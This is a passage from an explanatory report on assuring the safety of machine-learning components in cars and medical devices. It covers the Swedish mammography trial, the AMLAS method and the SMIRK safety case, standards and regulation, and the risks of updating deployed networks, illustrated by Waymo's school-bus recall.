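The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% range from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The trial was designed to test for a large increase, and its results make one unlikely, but they do not establish a decrease. In earlier results from the trial, radiologists using AI did 44% less reading and detected 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

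Roughly two thirds of the rise in sensitivity comes from screening finding more cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. The reported figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms, and finding those would have led to needless treatment. But epocrates reports that the AI group had fewer invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers, which suggests that at least some of the extra detections mattered.

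Radiologists in the trial saw the software's output and could be misled by it, so the result already includes any automation bias. A test set of old mammograms could not have supplied this evidence. It can include cancers that doctors diagnosed later, but the radiologists made their decisions before the software existed. Random assignment in the trial also makes it unlikely that the women in one group were healthier to begin with.

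The result applies only to the arrangement the trial tested, in which radiologists still read every examination and the software directed the second reader to the cases it flagged as risky. A hospital that used the same software to replace radiologists altogether could not rely on this result. The data on interval cancers also do not show whether fewer women die, which would take a longer follow-up to establish.

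## Making the case for deployment

The Swedish trial justified one way of using one program. Most manufacturers have no such trial, and must persuade a regulator that their test scores, proofs, road data and engineering analyses together show that a system is safe. An assurance case, also called a safety case, sets out that reasoning so that others can check it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, adopt a common definition of it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, "that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment".

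### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case begins with a claim that could turn out to be false. For the invented emergency brake, it could be that the car fails to brake in time in at most 1 encounter in 1,000. The context of the claim fixes the roads, the speeds, the software version and what counts as an encounter. Engineers then split the claim into sub-claims, each narrow enough for evidence to support it directly:

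| Sub-claim | Failures allowed per 10,000 encounters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network detects the pedestrian in time | 6 | 4,992 random encounters without a miss |
| The brakes stop the car in time once they receive the command | 3 | Braking tests on dry, wet and icy roads |
| The computer runs without a dangerous fault | 1 | Hardware analysis under existing standards |

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It may contradict the claim, as a collision in a customer's car would. It may also show that accurate evidence is not enough to support the claim, for example if all 4,992 encounters took place in a sunny city. Or it may show that the evidence is wrong, for example if the annotators overlooked the same pedestrians as the network. Engineers record each defeater and either answer it with more evidence or narrow the claim. A manufacturer without night data could restrict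 the claim to daytime, but the car would then need a reliable way to recognise dusk.

The split can also be incomplete. The Uber car in Tempe detected the pedestrian, and its computer and brakes worked, but its software suppressed the braking command for a second. All three sub-claims in the table could be true of a car that did the same, because none of them covers the software between the detector and the brakes.

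### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building such a case for a learned component. It supplies argument patterns for engineers to fill in and has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet, allowing for redundant parts and human supervision.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate these into measurable requirements on performance and robustness, such as finding people whatever their pose.
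3. **Data.** They specify what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and produce separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the network, record why they chose its design and settings, and check it on the internal test set.
5. **Verification.** They test the network on data that had no influence on its training, or prove properties of it.
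6. **Deployment.** They install the network, test the whole system in realistic scenarios and show that it can tolerate the errors they expect.

A bad result at any stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. If verification shows that the network fails in rain, they may need new data or a different requirement.

The method covers only the learned component. It takes the vehicle's safety requirements, including the acceptable level of risk, as given. Their correctness is an explicit assumption in the argument, and someone has to justify it in the safety case for the whole vehicle.

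The case depends mostly on the second stage, because a network's scores do not measure risk directly. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, misreading a 40 mph speed sign as 30 mph does less harm than misreading it as 70 mph.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system they built with Swedish industry partners. They published the software, the data and the complete safety case, which few manufacturers do. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever installing it in a real vehicle.

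Its operating conditions are deliberately easy. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The system works as follows:

1. A radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision.
2. If this is less than four seconds, a small version of the YOLO detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
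3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. Simple rules check whether the detection is physically plausible. Pedestrians do not fly, for example.
5. If nothing objects, the car brakes fully.

In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues identified two dangers, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated the missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, since the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do nothing about a sudden needless stop. The car therefore does not brake when the monitor in step 3 rejects a detection, so each rejection either prevents a needless stop or causes the car to miss a pedestrian.

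Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images:

| Requirement | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

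The network alone fails the third requirement, so SMIRK needs the monitor. The remaining false detections are inaccurate boxes around real pedestrians, mostly distant children, and braking for them would be right anyway.

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets every requirement, but the last row does not support this. Their requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but they tested against a limit of 3%. With the monitor switched on, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the required 1%.

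The limits have little to do with risk. The 93% comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues confirmed that SMIRK could reach it. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

### The construction worker

The simulator offers eight human figures. The developers trained SMIRK on a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a businessman. The final test used three others, with about 69,300 images of each:

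| Figure | Misses, network alone | Misses with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

On its own, the network missed the construction worker least often. The monitor then rejected him in more than 2,500 images, which account for 92% of all the misses it added, probably because nobody in the training data was dressed like him. If so, the monitor worked as intended by rejecting unfamiliar input, but the design treats unfamiliar input as if it were not a pedestrian.

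The published figures imply that nearly all of these misses happened within 50 metres. If the worker's images are spread over distance like the child's, SMIRK missed him in 8% to 9% of images at that range, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limit separately for children, whom they considered the hardest group, and found a miss rate of 0.8%, but they reported no such check for the worker. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object that the monitor has rejected once, so a single rejection can prevent braking for the whole encounter.

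Tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem. Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios out of 2,430 combinations and repeated each with slightly altered numbers. SMIRK started braking in every test. Eight of these tests involved the construction worker. If SMIRK failed in 9% of encounters with him, it would still pass all eight almost half the time (0.91⁸ ≈ 0.47).

A pass did not require the car to avoid the pedestrian, either. In one scenario, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres ahead. The network detected her at the first opportunity, but the car had slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second when it hit her. In another scenario, the car braked from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact.

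### Which claims the scores support

SMIRK's scores are strong evidence for some parts of its safety case and say nothing about others.

| Claim | Support from the scores | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The network finds upright pedestrians in simulated daylight | Strong: it found 99.9% of those within 80 m | None within the simulator, apart from more figures |
| The monitor rejects objects that are not pedestrians | Only for cubes, cones and similar shapes | Animals, road signs and other objects from real roads |
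| The system recognises people whatever their appearance | Contradicted by the construction worker | New training data or a different monitor, then a new test |
| Meeting the requirements keeps the risk acceptable | None | A target rate of harm and a calculation linking it to the limits |
| The driver brakes when SMIRK does not | None | Experiments with drivers |
| A real car would behave in the same way | None | Tests with real cameras, radar and brakes |

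(The 99.9% is higher than the 96.1% reported for the same distance because it leaves out images without a pedestrian.)

The claim about the driver is the reason for letting the monitor suppress braking. It comes from the judgement of the people at the hazard workshop, who may have underestimated automation complacency.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, which makes the false-alarm results particularly hard to transfer to real roads. They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape the same simple signature, and they accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

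### What the rules ask beyond performance

Regulators and standards bodies ask for much of the evidence in the last column of that table, though many of their documents on AI are still drafts. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal that contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and is meant to fit the European Union's AI Act to aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular fields of aviation.

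EASA accepted comments on Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper until 12 August 2026. The new issue covers operations without a human user present, reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (software that reasons with explicit rules). In September, EASA still presented both documents as proposals. In its framework, EASA asks for evidence about the data and the network, explanations suited to the user, a workable human role with training and a means of override, and attention to fairness. It also suggests that authorities ask an applicant what the system should not be used for.

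ED-324, also called ARP6983, would give manufacturers a more detailed process. The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing this standard together, and its publication has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE's working group web page, *WG-114*, once gave the end of 2025 as the target, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) later gave June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026, with the supporting guidance and use cases to follow in June 2027. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

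For cars and medical devices, the main documents are these:

| Document | Version | What it asks for beyond performance |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Control of faults in electronics and software, with stricter development at higher integrity levels |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | A search for conditions in which a system without faults is still dangerous |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, 2024 | Safety requirements for AI components and their data, with an argument that the components meet them |
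| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | A safety case for the whole automated vehicle, independent assessment, and indicators that test its claims in use |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software | Draft, January 2025 | Details of the data, results for groups of patients, information that users can understand, and a plan for monitoring |

ISO 21448 applies when a system behaves dangerously even though every part works as designed, such as when an automatic braking system fails to detect a man in a dark coat. Engineers list the conditions that could trigger such behavior, test the dangerous scenarios they know of and then look for others. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the design and start again. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but excludes deliberate attacks.

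UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address and leaves the manufacturer to argue that the evidence is sufficient. It sets no passing score, which suits a technology for which nobody knows the right threshold but makes the outcome depend heavily on the assessor. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", a document that ISO issues before a full standard exists.

The FDA's guidance documents are recommendations rather than law. Most AI devices reach the American market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Weaknesses that both devices share can go unnoticed in this comparison. Since 2014, the FDA has also recommended that manufacturers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the bloodstream, submit an assurance case. Separate guidance covers planned changes to a network after approval.

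### Is safer than people safe enough?

None of these documents settles how much risk is acceptable. One answer is to allow an automated system as soon as it does less harm than the people it replaces. Kalra and Groves of RAND examined this policy for cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled American road deaths if automated cars were allowed once the cars were 10% safer than the average driver, and compared this with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They varied how fast the cars would spread and improve. In the long run, waiting did not save more lives under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to hundreds of thousands more deaths.

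A simple calculation shows where the result comes from and what could reverse it. Take a country with 40,000 road deaths a year in which automated cars do a fifth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer prevent

40,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 800 deaths a year,

so releasing them ten years early saves 8,000 lives. Cars that are 90% safer prevent 7,200 deaths a year. If crashes of the early cars caused a backlash that took them off the road and delayed the better ones by 14 months, the delay would cost about 8,400 lives and cancel the gain. The case for early release is therefore strongest if experience on the road speeds up improvement, and it fails if early crashes set the technology back far enough.

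Another difficulty is that nobody can know before release that a car is 10% safer. Suppose human drivers would cause N deaths over some distance. The automated cars would cause about 0.1N fewer, while chance alone shifts the count by about √N. For the difference to stand out at 95% confidence,

0.1N ≥ 1.645 × √N, so N ≥ 271.

At the death rate in *Driving to Safety*, this test takes about 25 billion miles, more than 90 times what Waymo had driven by mid-2026. A car that really was 10% safer would still have only a 50% chance of passing. Supporters of early release can answer that injuries are far more common than deaths. At the human rate Waymo uses for comparison, 271 injury crashes take only about 72 million miles. But a company has to release its cars in some form before they can drive that far without a human at the wheel, and a drop in injuries may not bring a proportional drop in deaths.

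Average harm can also fall while some people face more risk. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and that automated cars would kill 20 and 45. Total deaths would fall by 35%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50%, and pedestrians get no benefit from the ride. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held that automated cars should be licensed only if they can be expected to do less harm than human drivers, and that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a low average rate of harm is not enough to make a vehicle safe.

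However, a rule that nobody may be worse off would be too strict, because it would forbid many devices that save lives. Early American airbags saved thousands of people but killed some children in front seats. Regulators allowed airbags to stay, but permitted less forceful ones and later required designs that were safer for children. The average benefit justified keeping airbags, and separate figures for children showed what had to change.

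The two sides disagree most when the advantage is small. A 10% improvement is too small to confirm before release and could easily hide a group that is worse off. If a company can show reductions of 80% or 90% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately, as Waymo reports for injuries, objections that deployment shifts risk unfairly are much weaker in the cities where it collected the data.

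### Criticism of assurance cases

Some safety engineers doubt that assurance cases are a good basis for such decisions. Nancy Leveson of MIT argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that they invite confirmation bias. People whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, whereas people doing a hazard analysis look for ways it could cause harm. The SMIRK paper is consistent with her concern, because it reports 2,600 misses of the construction worker but concludes that all the requirements are met.

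The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that work on it had suffered because people generally believed the Nimrod was safe anyway after decades of flying. The contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" when it handed over its work.

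There is also little direct evidence that assurance cases make systems safer. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a review for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, draws on more than 50 publications and on interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. These sources can show what people believe about the method, but they cannot replace a comparison of similar projects with and without it. Such a comparison would be hard because serious accidents are rare and companies that adopt assurance cases usually change other practices too.

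Engineers also have no accepted way to calculate how convincing a safety case is. If a claim depends on five sub-claims and they are 95% sure of each, they can be only 75% to 95% sure of the whole claim, depending on how the doubts overlap. Graydon and Holloway (2017) showed that published methods for calculating confidence in such arguments can give implausible results.

Defenders reply that the bias is a reason to change how people write and review the cases. In eliminative argumentation, developed by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein at Carnegie Mellon, confidence grows only as engineers identify defeaters and rule them out. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) also makes the search for defeaters part of the method. A manufacturer can reduce the bias by giving this search to people who gain nothing from approval, although they can still miss a defeater.

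Defenders of safety cases can also point out that standards prescribing development steps are no better supported. Such a standard relies on an unwritten argument that its steps produce safe systems, and for neural networks the steps are still under discussion. After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and call them "risk cases".

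Publishing a safety case also lets outsiders look for errors. Borg and colleagues published separate results for each group, so outsiders can find the problem with the construction worker. When a manufacturer keeps its safety case confidential, only reviewers it or the regulator chooses can look for such errors.

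## Updating a deployed network

An assurance case covers one version of a network, and manufacturers rarely keep a version for long. They retrain the network to fix a failure customers reported, add a category of object, or suit a new camera. Retraining can change every weight, so the network may behave differently even on inputs unrelated to the reason for the update. Even if the old version of the hypothetical brake passed the zero-failure rule by completing 2,995 encounters without a miss, the new version has not yet passed it.

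### Errors that an update adds

Suppose an update lowers the brake's miss rate from 1.0% of encounters to 0.8%. (Both rates are far above the target, but they make the sums easy.) The update fixes 0.5% of encounters and breaks 0.3%. Over 100,000 encounters:

| | New version detects | New version misses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 98,700 | 300 | 99,000 |
| Old version misses | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
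| All | 99,200 | 800 | 100,000 |

The 300 encounters that the old version handled and the new one misses are negative flips, and they make up more than a third of the new version's misses. They can surprise drivers, because people learn from experience where a system works. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) makes this point about software that advises people and changes between versions.

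A small test may not even show whether the update is an improvement. In 1,000 encounters, the manufacturer would expect about five fixes and three new misses, but chance could easily produce more new misses than fixes.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test samples that go from right to wrong. They compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would give a negative flip rate of about 5.2% and no gain in accuracy. When they replaced a small network with a larger one, the error rate fell from 30.2% to 25.9%. The larger network corrected the smaller one's errors on 9.3% of the images but introduced new errors on 4.9%.

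Negative flips are more common when an update adds categories. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) reports a negative flip rate of 9.2% on ImageNet when the new version also had to learn new categories. These tasks are harder than detecting a nearby pedestrian, so the rates do not apply to the brake, but they show that the negative flip rate can be as large as the net improvement in accuracy.

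Some papers count flips only among the samples the old version got right, as *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) does for language models. By that count, the 4.9% above becomes 7.0%. Flips are hard to predict. Yan and colleagues found that flipped images tended to have high uncertainty, but uncertainty did not clearly separate them from the rest.

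Commercial medical software shows the same pattern. The Swedish screening trial used version 1.7 of the program Transpara, and two radiologists read an examination only if it got the top score of 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The AUC was 0.908 for version 1.7 and 0.928 for version 2.1.

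| | Gained the top score | Lost the top score |
|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 58 | 11 |
| 200 interval cancers | 23 | 24 |

Under the Swedish procedure, 81 of these cancers would have gained a second reader and 35 would have lost one. Six of the ten invasive screening cancers that lost the top score were of the most aggressive grade, compared with about a quarter of all invasive cancers found at screening. Ten tumours are too few for a firm conclusion, but someone looking only at an average would have had no reason to check them. Larsen and colleagues think that version 2.1 might find even more cancers than were found in the trial, which is plausible but was not tested there.

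### Training for fewer flips

The usual remedy is distillation, which trains the new network to imitate the old one. Imitating its mistakes would be pointless, so Yan and colleagues gave more weight to the images it got right. They minimised

usual loss + λ × sum of [α + β·c(x)] × D(new output, old output),

where c(x) is 1 if the old network was right about image x and 0 otherwise, D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and λ sets how much imitation counts. With α = 1 and β = 5, an image that the old network got right counts six times as much.

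For the upgrade to a larger network, this cut negative flips from 4.9% to 2.9% and lowered accuracy by about half a point. When the upgrade also included more training data, flips fell from 3.6% to 2.3%, but accuracy dropped much more. The error rate rose from 23.8% to 28.6%, because a network that imitates its predecessor also learns less. A manufacturer who accepted that trade-off would deploy a network that misses more people overall, though fewer of those the old network detected.

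Ensembles of 16 networks reduced flips to about 1.6% without losing accuracy, but they need 16 times the computation. Ricci and colleagues instead trained the network to keep a wider margin around the old categories and to imitate both the old version and a separately trained new one. This reduced flips from 9.2% to 6.1% at almost the same overall error rate, but required training an extra network.

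Developers can also average the old and new weights, as *RAGFlip* (2026) mentions. Or they can keep both versions and choose between their outputs, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes. If the brake ran both versions and braked whenever either detected a pedestrian, it would miss only the 0.5% of encounters that both versions miss, so the update would introduce no new misses. But it would need twice the computing and would brake for either version's false alarms.

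If developers continue training a network on new cases alone, it can lose much of what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) reports that mixing saved older samples into the training helps prevent this.

### Releasing a new version

In a careful update, engineers first freeze the new version by storing its exact weights, code, settings and training data under one version number, so that every later test uses the same version. *AWML* (2025), a framework for driving software, gives version numbers to a shared base network and to the product networks that developers fine-tune from it. A new base leads to new versions of the products. Freezing fails when something outside the stored version changes, such as the camera's own software.

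Next, engineers analyse what changed and which safety claims depend on it. In ordinary software they can trace which functions use an altered line, but after retraining a network they cannot rule out a change in its output on any input. Other parts of the system may also depend on how the old network behaved. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) studies driving systems in which later networks use the perception network's internal features, so updating the perception network can disrupt the driving. It compares retraining the later networks with inserting a small layer that translates the new features for them.

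Regression tests then check that the new version still handles known hazards, including every failure that engineers have already fixed. The pass mark should apply to each hazard separately. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for car images that had to be updated without regression in one chosen class. The Fujitsu team suppressed the regression by changing what the repair software optimised. Engineers should also repeat robustness tests, because *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that an updated network can lose resistance to attack on inputs where the old version had it. Regression tests cover only known hazards, and they lose value if developers train on the test recordings.

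In a silent trial, the new version runs in customers' cars without controlling them. If 100,000 cars each drive 40 km a day, together they have 40 encounters a day and reach 2,995 in about 75 days. People need to review only the cases where the two versions disagree, which greatly reduces labelling. But the trial cannot reveal pedestrians that both versions miss, or what would have happened if the new version had braked.

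A staged release gives the new version control of a few cars first. It exposes frequent problems, such as needless braking, much better than rare ones. If 1% of the fleet gets the update, those cars will have about 12 encounters with pedestrians in a month. A braking system that missed a quarter of pedestrians would probably fail at least once in that time, but one that missed 1% would have an 89% chance of finishing the month without a failure.

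The manufacturer should decide before release what will trigger a return to the old version, because afterwards there will be pressure to explain each failure away. Rolling back also restores the old faults. In the worked example, it would remove 300 misses per 100,000 encounters and bring back 500. Rolling back would then make sense only if the 300 new misses do more harm than the 500 old ones, or if engineers can restrict where the car drives until they have a better version.

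### Drift when the truth arrives late

A frozen network can get worse when the systems around it change. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested unchanged models on ultrasound measurements of breast lesions before and after the manufacturer updated the scanner's software. The AUC rose for two models, in one case from 0.872 to 0.934, and fell for a third from 0.894 to 0.847. Telling whether a model had improved or worsened required the true diagnoses, which came from biopsies or two years of follow-up.

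Breast screening has the same delay. At the trial's rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year expects about 18, and chance can move that number by about eight either way. A 50% increase would barely exceed that variation. The count would be complete only after two years, and by then the developer may have updated the software. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a program whose developer updated it in months 9 and 15 of monitored use.

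Hospitals can watch for causes of drift while they wait. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* examined the technical data stored with images from 498 British systems and found a range of processing versions and settings. It did not measure how these differences affect AI, but a change in the technical data is a good reason to retest a network immediately.

In driving, the correct answer may never become available, because a missed pedestrian who steps back leaves no record. *AdaptAV* (2026) uses a larger network in the cloud to flag errors by the car's network, which it updates continuously. In its example, both networks learned from the same public dataset, so they may well miss the same people. A record made independently of both networks is a better check. For example, Austin's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass while children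 are boarding, and in 2025 those cameras began to record Waymo's cars.

### Approval in advance and recall afterwards

Regulators can control updates before release or act when one goes wrong. For medical devices, the FDA now lets a manufacturer seek approval for a range of future changes along with the device itself. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan contain:

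1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their impact.

The manufacturer can then make each planned change without a new submission. For example, the maker of an eye-screening network might plan to retrain it for another camera and commit to a minimum sensitivity on both the old and new cameras. Changing it to diagnose a different disease would fall outside that plan.

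If an update plan allows each version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 85% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original prevents this. A limit on negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, would also catch new errors that an average can hide.

Vehicle regulators differ on whether updates need approval. Under UN Regulation 156, which the European Union applies, manufacturers must run an approved system for managing updates, and they need an extended approval if an update affects something the authorities had approved. The United States doesn't require approval. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles and must report and remedy safety defects. A remedy delivered over the air still counts as a recall.

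NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes a fault that an update introduced. Waymo's cars had long included a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September and recorded the first known case on 22 September. It installed a fix in stages from 5 to 17 November and formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December, by which time no collisions had occurred.

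The violations continued. Waymo spent four hours in December testing two cars with seven of Austin's buses, but two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January the district had counted 24. One of them had a different cause, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past.

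In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had been adequate, since most of the incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The fix may have removed the fault it targeted and still left the hazard, which had at least one other cause. Later changes may have ended the problem, although the months since March include the summer holidays. (People do this too. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, but without the distances driven near buses nobody can say whether Waymo's cars were worse.)

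Sometimes there is no fix to install. NHTSA reports that, as part of a recall, Waymo restricted motorway driving because of construction zones while it developed a remedy.

### Quick fixes and long records

The argument for frequent updates is that known hazards hurt people while engineers gather evidence. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known case to a fix in every car, and owners of ordinary cars often take far longer to visit a workshop. In the worked example, delaying the update for a 75-day silent trial means about 3,000 encounters at a miss rate of 1.0% instead of 0.8%, or six extra misses. If the update had instead raised the miss rate to 2%, releasing it immediately would have caused 30 extra misses over the same period. Immediate release therefore leads to fewer misses on average only if the chance of such a bad update is below one in six.

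The company's past updates give some idea of that chance. Seventeen good updates in a row would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the chance of a bad update is below one in six, provided the next update resembles the earlier ones. An update that replaces the architecture would not resemble earlier ones that each added a thousand images.

However, a manufacturer who updates monthly never has much evidence about the version on the road. Each version of the brake would have about 1,200 encounters, and a perfect record over those would only support the claim that the miss rate is below 0.25%. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA, but the release with the school-bus fault came a month later, so those miles could not have revealed the fault. A crash record that spans many versions is better evidence about how well a company manages its updates than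 about its latest software.

Some evidence can carry over if the manufacturer limits how much worse the new version can be. The table of flips gives a simple bound:

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + negative flip rate.

If a long record shows that the old brake misses fewer than 1 encounter in 10,000 (0.01%), its detections can serve as labels for the new one. About 3,330 encounters in a silent trial without a negative flip would then put the flip rate below 0.09%, and so the new miss rate below the target of 0.1%. The combined confidence is at least 90%, since each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. This method takes slightly more encounters than a fresh test but hardly any labelling.

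The manufacturer can also run the new network on stored images of past encounters. These images are fresh evidence about detection if nobody used them to train or select the network.

An assessor can also start from the belief that the new version is no worse. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) cites conservative Bayesian work on systems that replace older ones. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the old brake misses at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that the update made it no worse. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the new brake meets the same rate. By the conservative calculation used earlier, about 1,340 encounters without a miss are then enough, compared with 2,995 without the old record. If the assessor is only 50% confident that the update made the brake no worse, the assessor needs about 3,490, which is more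 than without the old record.

Proofs are easier to renew, because engineers can run the same tool on the new weights. Evidence about unchanged parts should also remain valid, but only if those parts still receive the kind of input engineers tested them on. Waymo's feature for priority vehicles was already in the cars before August 2025, and it became dangerous when another part of the software began sending it different predictions.
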